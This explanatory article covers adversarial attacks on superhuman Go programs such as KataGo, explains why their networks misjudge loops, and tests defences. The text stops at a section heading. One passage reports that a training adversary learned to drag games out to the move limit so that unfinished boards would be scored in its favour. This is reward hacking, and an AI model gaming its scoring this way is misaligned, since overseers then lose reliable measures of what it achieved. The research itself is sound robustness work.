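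| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic | Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cyclic | Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic | Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

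The patch didn't cause the new weakness, since the original program lost just as badly. Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of that training added little, since a version saved at 7.6% of KataGo's total already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. That is too wide to tell whether KataGo is less vulnerable at ten million visits than at one million.

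Other evidence shows that search does help. A Go expert on the team found the last position that KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But those losses were to an older adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had faced much deeper search in training, and it set traps that KataGo had to spot earlier. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the older adversary's wins. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move every time.

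The adversary didn't rely mostly on loops until about 270 million training steps. At about 220 million, it was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a huge group with few liberties, which often didn't form a loop. This hardly ever worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It also worked less well against a much earlier and weaker KataGo network, which the team's expert thinks was saved by playing many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. The final adversary builds loops only on boards of at least 12 lines by 12 and wins only on those boards, which is some further evidence that the loop matters.

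### A game lost at move 189

In a game that Wang and colleagues published with commentary, the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, makes poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. A strong human playing Black from that position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards, the group looks dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this helps later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

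At move 74, the adversary begins to use its apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. The encirclement takes more than a hundred moves, during which KataGo connects its stones into a loop. Until White's move 189, KataGo could save the loop with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing can save the loop, though the game goes on for another 109 moves.

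In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late, often one move before the capture. In some games its estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the loop but played the wrong move, sometimes because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search and so did not predict that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. KataGo may have detected the threat, but its moves were also typical of a player finishing off a game with a large lead.

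### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

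The low rates are therefore weak evidence about whether the other programs share the weakness. KataGo's creator, David Wu, tested this by giving positions with cyclic groups to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo. All three badly misjudged them, just as KataGo did. Wu suggests that the adversary did worse against the others mainly because nobody had trained it to steer them into such positions.

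People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games, then beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move. In the game against KataGo, he had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the loop. He had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

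On an online Go server called KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available, a version of KataGo run by somebody unconnected with the research. He then won after giving the program three, five and even nine handicap stones, which are extra stones a player has on the board before the game starts. A human professional given nine would beat practically anybody. Other players have used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack as simple enough for an amateur.

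Pelrine's wins also show that a person could understand the adversary's strategy and apply it to new positions and different programs, so the adversary had not merely memorised sequences of moves that confuse one network.

### Why a rating cannot record the weakness

The adversary is a weak player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In a month on KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, and might have done slightly better with an accurate model of them.

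Go players, like chess players, often measure strength with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. Ignoring draws, a player rated R₁ beats a player rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so the higher-rated player should win more than half the time. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If K, M and A are the ratings of KataGo, a typical amateur and the adversary, these results require K > M, M > A and A > K. But K > M and M > A imply K > A, which contradicts A > K, so no set of ratings fits all three results.

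The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, on a scale where the best human stood at 3,845. Those games would therefore give the adversary a rating above 5,100, although novices can beat it. A table of results for every pair of players would record both its wins over KataGo and its losses to novices, but only if somebody had thought to include the adversary.

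The estimate of KataGo's strength also assumes that ratings are consistent in this way. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won 20 games out of 20 against four of the world's top 30 players, and used games between programs to link its rating to KataGo's. This method is reasonable for programs that all play ordinary Go, and with thousands of visits KataGo's estimated lead over the best human is large enough that a sizeable error wouldn't erase it. But the method doesn't cover opponents who play in a way that none of those programs did.

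### KataGo against the top-ranked human in 2026

A match in July 2026 gives a more recent measure of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

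IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the first two games. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning started at 99% but began to slip after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. He resigned after 245 moves. In the second, he steered the opening into a long standard sequence that filled nearly a quarter of the board by move 53 and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 89%. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, mostly because he avoided fights and secured territory.

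None of these accounts describes a cyclic group or any other known exploit, though the opening of the second game used to work as one. It was the "flying dagger", which is so complicated that Go programs used to make mistakes in it. KataGo's developers had dealt with this by adding a large collection of its variations to the training. Shin's estimated chance of winning stayed at 99% throughout the opening, so he seems to have used it to leave less of the board open rather than to trick the program.

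The handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start of the second and third games, and KataGo recovered 14 points in one and 7 in the other. A player protecting a lead will give up some points for safety, so these figures don't measure the difference in strength exactly, but they are consistent with KataGo still being the stronger player on equal terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it. Shin beat it in official games, with a handicap, by playing good Go.

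A month later, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explained that researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and that people then found they could do the same with messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He called this exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. The article refers loosely to AlphaGo, but the details match the cyclic attack on KataGo. His remarks show that a leading professional takes the weakness seriously, but he gave no game records or results to establish which current programs still have it.

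Shin's match doesn't settle that question either. He faced a version of KataGo years newer than the one in the 2022 tests, and its developers had since added cyclic positions to the training. The reports also give KataGo's thinking time in seconds rather than visits, which makes the settings hard to compare with those in the 2022 tests.

### Can a program with this weakness be superhuman?

Wu described his tests in an online discussion that began with a post arguing that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet, because strong human players could beat the best ones. Critics replied that the credit belonged largely to a computer, which had needed a substantial fraction of KataGo's training compute to find the attack. The post's author answered that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. A player still has to learn the idea and work out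 how to use it at the board.

One critic compared the attack to practising millions of times against a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top chess player, and said it would then be unclear whether the human or the computer had beaten him. The post's author agreed that a computer might find flaws in Carlsen's play, but expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo is a novice. Unlike Carlsen, who would change his play after a few strange losses, KataGo keeps the same weights from one game to the next.

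Much of this disagreement comes from using "superhuman" for both average-case and worst-case performance. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to play better Go than it does; even the world's top player needed a two-stone start to win his match. In the worst case, the 2022 version was worse than many amateurs, who would have saved the group at move 189. Players can mostly rely on KataGo's rating when they use it to review their own games, but the rating is a poor guide to whether it will beat an opponent who knows the cyclic attack.

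## Why does the Go network misjudge these positions?

KataGo's network rates some large loops of stones as safe when even a novice could see the danger. To find out where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of nearly identical boards, only one of which contains a complete loop.

### Boards that differ by a stone or two

The first pair is based on an artificial position with few moves left. Swapping the colours of two stones breaks the loop but leaves the score, the liberties, the fate of every group and the best next moves unchanged. The second pair comes from a game that one of the researchers played against KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone breaks the loop and alters the score by at most one point. In both pairs, KataGo has already lost the group, whether or not the loop is complete. But many versions of its network, running without search,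 evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently.

In the third pair, adapted from a game against the adversary, the group is safe and KataGo is winning. Moving one stone one space either completes the loop or leaves a gap that KataGo could still fill. In the fourth pair, a control from the same game, the near-loop is already broken, so moving a stone affects neither the loop nor the game.

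Pairs like these are more informative than a collection of lost games. In a lost game, the loop is also a very large group with an enemy group inside it, and either feature might cause the error, whereas the pairs keep both nearly constant.

Wu, KataGo's creator, has made similar edits to many other positions. One participant in an online discussion doubted that loops were the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-or-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since the network solves such problems until a large loop is present. When he cut the loop but kept the inner group surrounded, the error went away. It made no difference whether most of the loop's liberties lay outside it or next to the inner group.

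### Which activations change

KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer computed a new value for every point on the board from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Each such set of 19 × 19 values is called a channel, and most layers had 256 channels.

Wang and colleagues compared the version of the network that the adversary had attacked with four older and four newer saved versions. The newest two had also trained on cyclic positions. On the board with the complete loop from the second pair, all nine versions had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version's activations gradually diverged from those of the attacked version. The difference was clear from about layer 16 and sharper at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers first averaged each channel over the whole board, both versions trained on cyclic positions differed from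 the rest after about layer 21. The two newer versions without cyclic training stayed much closer to the attacked one, so ordinary further training probably doesn't explain the difference.

At layer 26, two or three channels stood out, especially two the researchers label M4 and K15. Their values differed across the entire board between the attacked version of the network and the newest one. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the complete loop with the broken one in the attacked version alone. Retraining the network on loops therefore affected these channels in much the same way as breaking the loop.

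M4 and K15 also stood out in the artificial pair and, more faintly, in the pair where the group is safe, but not in the control pair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect was fainter for the safe group because that group would live with or without the loop. Another possibility is that the network treats a nearly complete loop much like a complete one. It did misjudge the group in the game lost at move 189, where the loop was still one stone short.

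With 256 channels in each of about 40 layers, a few will look unusual in any single comparison, but the same two are unlikely to recur by chance in three pairs and again after retraining. It is much less clear what they represent. A loop occupies only part of the board, but these channels change everywhere at once. KataGo's network uses global pooling, which summarizes a channel over the whole board and passes the result to every point. A channel that carried the network's estimate of who is winning could therefore change everywhere whenever that estimate changed, and the estimate changed dramatically in the first two pairs.

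M4 and K15 may reflect the misjudgement rather than cause it. The control pair can't rule this out, because nothing in it should change the estimate either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels may not be the root cause, since the retrained networks begin to diverge several layers earlier.

### Counting the same liberty twice

Wu hypothesizes that the network adds up the liberties of a long group gradually, passing partial counts from stone to stone, because a convolutional layer can move information only one point at a time. In his hypothesis, these counts don't record where they started, so a count can travel all the way round a loop and include the same liberties again.

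Number the stones along a group and let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, assigning any liberty that touches two stones to just one of them. Let a(i, t) be the count that has reached stone i from its left after t steps. It starts at zero and follows the rule

a(i, t) = ℓ(i − 1) + a(i − 1, t − 1).

Let b(i, t) be the same count arriving from the right. The total at stone i is then

c(i, t) = ℓ(i) + a(i, t) + b(i, t).

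In a row of 20 stones with three liberties in all, the counts from both ends have reached every stone after 19 steps, and c is 3 everywhere. More steps change nothing, because there are no liberties beyond the ends.

Joining the ends makes a loop, still with three liberties. At a stone with no liberties of its own, the counts from the left and right have each gone all the way round after 20 steps and reached 3, for a total of 6. After 40 steps the total is 12, so the group looks four times as hard to capture, though the opponent still needs only three moves to fill the liberties. Replacing one of the loop's stones with an enemy stone makes it a row again, and if that doesn't affect the liberties, the count returns to 3.

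A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Wu doesn't expect small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single empty point, to cause trouble. A few layers can cover the whole loop, and such rings are extremely common in training games.

The simplest version of this hypothesis has a problem, because KataGo's network doesn't have to count liberties itself. A conventional program counts them and supplies the results as inputs. Wu's comments on other Go networks suggest how the hypothesis could still be right. He points out that strong players care about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, but the opponent must connect some stones before safely filling one of them. Capturing the group then takes three moves, although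 its liberty count is two. The network still has to compute something like this number of moves itself.

Wu also believes that the same error affects eyes, which are empty spaces enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at the same time. If a network counts one eye twice round a loop, it will treat a vulnerable group as safe. That would explain why KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. Overcounting liberties wouldn't necessarily have as large an effect, because the value of extra liberties depends on the surrounding groups. Wu recommends studying eyes first for this reason.

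### Why self-play didn't correct it

Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. A method that fails only on such loops would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, counting the case where the details are wrong but the main reason is still the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data.

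He also cites a change to KataGo's training. Its developers started a small fraction of self-play games from cyclic positions, and within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions. This is good evidence that the network had previously seen too few loops. It is weaker evidence for double counting, because training on such positions would probably reduce the error whatever its cause.

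Later results weaken the half of the explanation that blames convolution. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a transformer, in which any point can exchange information with any other within a single layer. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays against a copy of itself may explore too few kinds of position.

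But self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the error either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer layers in three of its ten blocks. Both then played 720 games against the cyclic adversary from openings that already contained a loop. The convolutional network lost 70%, and the one with transformer layers lost 24%. Some of the losses may have occurred because small networks are weak, but the difference suggests that architecture affects how severe the error is.

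Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On the loops, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. The mixed network was much less confidently wrong, but on average its predictions were no better than predicting 0 for every point, which would give an error of 1.

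All these networks learned from games, played by people or programs, in which large vulnerable loops are rare. So far, the evidence supports the scarce-data half of Wu's explanation better than the other half.

### A rule that hardly ever matters

Tseng and colleagues found a second error that has a similar explanation but doesn't involve a loop. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a group it had nearly captured comes back to life. They call this the gift attack.

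This failure depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo adds a second stone next to one that is already in danger, and the opponent places a stone that captures both. Capturing that stone in return would restore the position from before KataGo added its second stone, so superko forbids it. Tseng and colleagues point out that adding the second stone wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule.

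KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves those rules currently forbid. When KataGo makes the gift, however, the forbidden move is still two moves away, so the input doesn't mark it yet.

Wu found that the network's predictions without search stayed the same when he changed the superko setting. He says the choice of superko rule is irrelevant in well over 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and applied this to the rare case where it isn't. Because the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, search corrects it more easily than the cyclic error.

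Changing one input and watching the output directly shows that the network was ignoring the rule in those positions. We can still only guess why it learned to do so.

### Tracing how Leela Zero reads a ladder

A 2023 study of the Go program Leela Zero went further than the work on KataGo, because the researcher changed activations inside the network and measured the effect on its moves. The study examined the ladder, one of the first tactics that beginners learn. The attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender extends it in the only way possible, and the attacker threatens again, so the stones form a zigzag across the board. The attacker captures the whole group if the zigzag reaches the edge, but the group escapes if the zigzag first reaches a suitably placed defending stone, called a ladder breaker.

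Ladders are hard for convolutional networks because the outcome can depend on a stone at the far end of the board. KataGo's developers dealt with this by using a separate program to compute the outcome and giving it to the network as an input. Leela Zero has no such input, so its network must work out ladders from the stones alone.

The researcher built 50 pairs of boards, each with and without a ladder breaker. Without one, Leela Zero's network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With one, the figure fell to 3.4%. The next step was activation patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Here the network ran on the board without a breaker, and the replacements came from the board with one. If L is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move, the effect of a replacement is

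(L with the replacement − L without a breaker) / (L with a breaker − L without a breaker).

An effect of 0% means the replaced activations made no difference, and 100% means they account for the whole change in the network's judgement.

Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. On the figures above, that would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. Each block of layers in Leela Zero can carry information at most two board points, and channel 118 registered the breaker almost as soon as information about it could arrive.

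Even so, this explained only part of the computation. Channel 118 hardly changed when the researcher moved a stone to remove the ladder, so it doesn't detect ladders. It also handles ladders in only one of four directions, though similar channels seem to exist for the others. When the researcher tried to trace how the channel gets its values, 154 components from the first four layers accounted for less than half of its effect.

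To test for ladders, Ju and colleagues froze their two networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender would escape. On a test set with equal numbers of escapes and captures, this output was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. These accuracies indicate how much information about ladders the output could extract from each network, but not whether the network uses that information to choose moves, which patching does test.

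By reading the weights that produce Leela Zero's move probabilities, the researcher also found that the network stores most of its information about passing along the top edge of the board, with a small contribution from the third row from the bottom. The researcher therefore predicted that certain positions would make a pass more likely in one orientation than in the other three, although the rules of Go treat all four alike. In a position constructed to test this, the probability of a pass was two to three times as high in the predicted orientation. The flaw is minor, but the researcher found it in the weights before anybody had seen it in the outputs.

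### What would establish the cause

The Leela Zero study didn't examine the cyclic attack, and a related attempt to study how the program counts liberties made little progress. No later published work seems to trace the cyclic error through KataGo's network. Chess researchers have continued to develop the methods. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching on boards with a minimal change that alters the best move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activations into features and uses programmed rules to check what each feature responds to.

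For KataGo, the evidence comes from three test pairs and one control, and nobody has reported changing the suspect channels to see what happens. A direct test would run the network on a board with a complete loop while copying in the values of channels M4 and K15 from the matching board with a broken loop. If the network then judges the group correctly, the error passes through those channels. Copying in the same number of other channels should have little effect, and copying the complete-loop values of M4 and K15 into the broken-loop board should create the error there.

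Even after a clear success, M4 and K15 might simply carry the network's overall estimate. To test this, a researcher would need pairs of positions that contain no loop and differ by an extra stone that saves an ordinary group. If the two channels change just as much in these pairs, they aren't specific to loops. The researcher would then have to search earlier layers for the first small set of activations whose replacement corrects the error on loops without changing how the network judges ordinary groups.

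If Wu's hypothesis is right and a count travels round the loop, interrupting it at any one stone should correct the judgement. A researcher could test this by replacing the activations at a single stone, layer after layer, with those from the board where the loop is broken. The hypothesis also predicts a difference between loops with one eye and loops with none, because double counting would turn one eye into two but leave zero unchanged. Either test would need many positions, including some that the researcher set aside before choosing which channels to examine.

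All of this requires knowing that loops are the problem. Some Go programmers knew before the attack that networks could misjudge large loops, but Wang and colleagues learned of it only after training their adversary. They then examined the activations, using loops to choose what to compare. They therefore used KataGo's activations to study a failure they already knew about, not to discover it.

AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announces that the Go analysis service has switched to a new KataGo network based on transformers, which it says makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for loops, though Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the remaining difficulties for Go programs. The channels M4 and K15 belong to the old network, so anyone studying the new one would have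 to check whether it makes the same mistake, then look for the cause from scratch.

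## Does training on a discovered failure remove it?

Developers can train a system on a failure without knowing what causes it. KataGo's developers trained it on the cyclic attack after Wang and colleagues published that attack, which captures a large loop of stones that the program wrongly treats as safe. Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. All the defended programs did far better than the 2022 version of KataGo against the original adversary, but all still lost to new adversaries that built loops.

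### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, one of which is human-robustness. A program is human-robust if no opponent can lead it into a losing blunder that a person would avoid. To make this precise, they imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses when a person of ordinary skill picks the move instead of the program. The program isn't human-robust if the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result without hindsight. The observer chooses the moments because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's failures. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, Go beginners often waste moves capturing stones that can't escape, which may happen to stop an adversary from using those stones later.

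This standard applies only to a stated set of opponents. Without that limit, no machine could meet it, because we can imagine an unbeatable opponent that resigns as soon as a human takes over.

The second definition concerns the cost of an attack. Let π be a program that uses a fixed amount of computation per move. Its training-compute robustness at level p is

C(p) = the least computation that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

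where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack only puts an upper limit on C(p). If an adversary wins 75% of its games after 3,671 days of training on one graphics processor, C(0.25) is at most 3,671 days. One upper limit requires no attack at all. Anyone who repeats the program's own training gets an equal opponent, which should win half the games, so C(0.5) can't exceed the cost of training π. An attacker who has the program's weights can simply copy it, at no training cost.

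The third definition, which the researchers call more speculative, is inference-compute robustness. It measures how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. As a baseline, they measured how much search each program needs to beat a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. The copy plays Go very well, whereas the original cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, so a robust program should need much less search to beat such an adversary than to beat the copy. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest new adversaries than to beat their own copies.

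### KataGo's extra training positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players then found other kinds of loops that KataGo misjudged. The developers added positions with those loops too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This worked well against the original adversary. The KataGo network released in May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. In the table, the adversaries use 600 visits per move. The last column gives the number of days of training on one V100 graphics processor that each adversary needed beyond the earlier one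 it started from.

| KataGo network | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Added training (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% | – |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Same large-loop adversary | 65,536 | 56% | – |

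The researchers estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks are superhuman with only 64 visits, so all the results against them are for superhuman settings.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, describes a game won by the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo, with 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and kept doing so over the following moves. At move 344, the same mistake saved a group of the adversary's stones, and KataGo lost the game by repeating it on the left side of the board at move 366.

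The attack's success falls off sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits, and the adversary never beat the 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions this adversary creates. The flaw therefore seems to predate the December 2023 network, and the adversary had learned to steer only certain networks into those positions.

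Training this adversary also showed how a search can produce wins that aren't failures of the victim. The adversary learned to drag out games until they reached a limit of about 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. It could be ahead then even if it would have lost the finished game. The researchers began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. When they penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, the share fell to zero.

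In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training. By May, the win rate of the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 of its games at that setting. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network. It learned to build a bigger, oblong loop and won most of its games even at 65,536 visits.

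People could still beat the defended program too, though some attacks had become hard to copy. Pelrine failed more than 20 times to repeat the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network with 512 visits. He succeeded when his last threat against the loop was also an ordinary attempt to capture other stones, which may have made the danger harder for KataGo's search to find. He won with the large loop on his third attempt, against KataGo with 4,096 visits. His gift attack worked against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

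### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by alternating attack and defence. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

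They also used far more adversarial games than KataGo's developers had. In the defence stages, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. It played whole games rather than starting from hand-written positions, so nobody had to work out which features of a position mattered. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman.

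With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played very poor Go, and KataGo remained vulnerable when it had almost no search.

The ninth adversary, which trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the original adversary and running all nine rounds took 26% as much compute as KataGo's original training plus everything up to the final defence. The paper's introduction gives win rates of 90% for this attack and 92% for an attack on KataGo's own defence, but it doesn't state the number of visits, so those rates can't be compared with the ones above.

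An outside attacker would probably not have the intermediate versions of KataGo, so the researchers trained two more adversaries against only the final version. The first started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it relied on loops. It still learned to build loops, and won 81% of games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as KataGo. The second started from the finished original adversary and needed only 211 more days on one graphics processor to win 91% at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4% and 5%.

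These adversaries used 600 visits against KataGo's 512, but they didn't win by searching more. About half of an adversary's visits run its own network, which is much smaller than KataGo's. With only 64 visits, these adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their 512-visit victims.

Nine rounds therefore gave KataGo real protection from the two outside attacks when it searched deeply, but the ninth adversary shows that weaknesses remained even with deep search. Every adversary in the series captured loops. They differed mainly in the group inside the loop, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds and a compact diamond in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to a person, because an amateur can defeat any of the attacks by capturing the inner group, which has few liberties, before the adversary captures the loop. None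 of the defended programs is human-robust by the definition above.

Wu thinks each adversary finds one or two of the many flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and exploits those. A loop can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the groups inside and around it can have any number of liberties. These features combine in a vast number of ways, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to loops. On this view, a round of defence teaches the network about some of these combinations, and the next adversary exploits others.

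### Replacing the network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches, here two points by two. They chose this design because most Go programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks. The program learned entirely from games against itself, with no training on attacks.

The researchers estimate that the vision-transformer program, which uses a different kind of network from KataGo, played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536, it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's annotated games, attributes the loss to the "flying dagger" opening, which had once troubled KataGo too. The researchers didn't have the training positions that had fixed this weakness in KataGo.

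The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 more days of training on one graphics processor, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. It was also very successful against a small convolutional network trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers.

The transformer made the same error on small boards, which suggests that the failure wasn't only because its 16 layers were too few to follow a long loop. On an 11 × 11 board where Black was winning, the transformer with 512 visits gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

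A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks looks more promising. Ju and colleagues built one called ResTNet and found that the order of the blocks matters. Their best mixture placed each transformer block after two convolutional ones. On a 9 × 9 board with two seconds per move, it won 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 55% for an all-convolutional version and 40% for an all-transformer one.

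The mixture lost to the cyclic adversary less often on the full board, in 24% of games instead of 70%, but this is limited evidence. The adversary was Wang and colleagues' original, which had never trained against ResTNet. The games started from only 24 openings, played 30 times each. These openings came from that adversary's games against KataGo, so they sample its style of loop and not the larger or more compact loops that later adversaries built. The test was demanding in one respect, because the adversary didn't have to lure the program into making a loop first.

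Ju and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the mixed network handles the known attack better, but it doesn't show how the network would perform against an adversary trained to beat it. They leave other adversarial strategies to future work.

KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its update log, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026. The first transformer networks joined its main training run on 25 August, and the strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. In September, the developers said that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

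Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The ratings can't replace such a test, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. Tseng and colleagues had already left out the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because adapting their attack software to run them would have taken extra engineering. It is therefore unknown whether the current version of KataGo still has the cyclic weakness.

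### What the old attacks can measure

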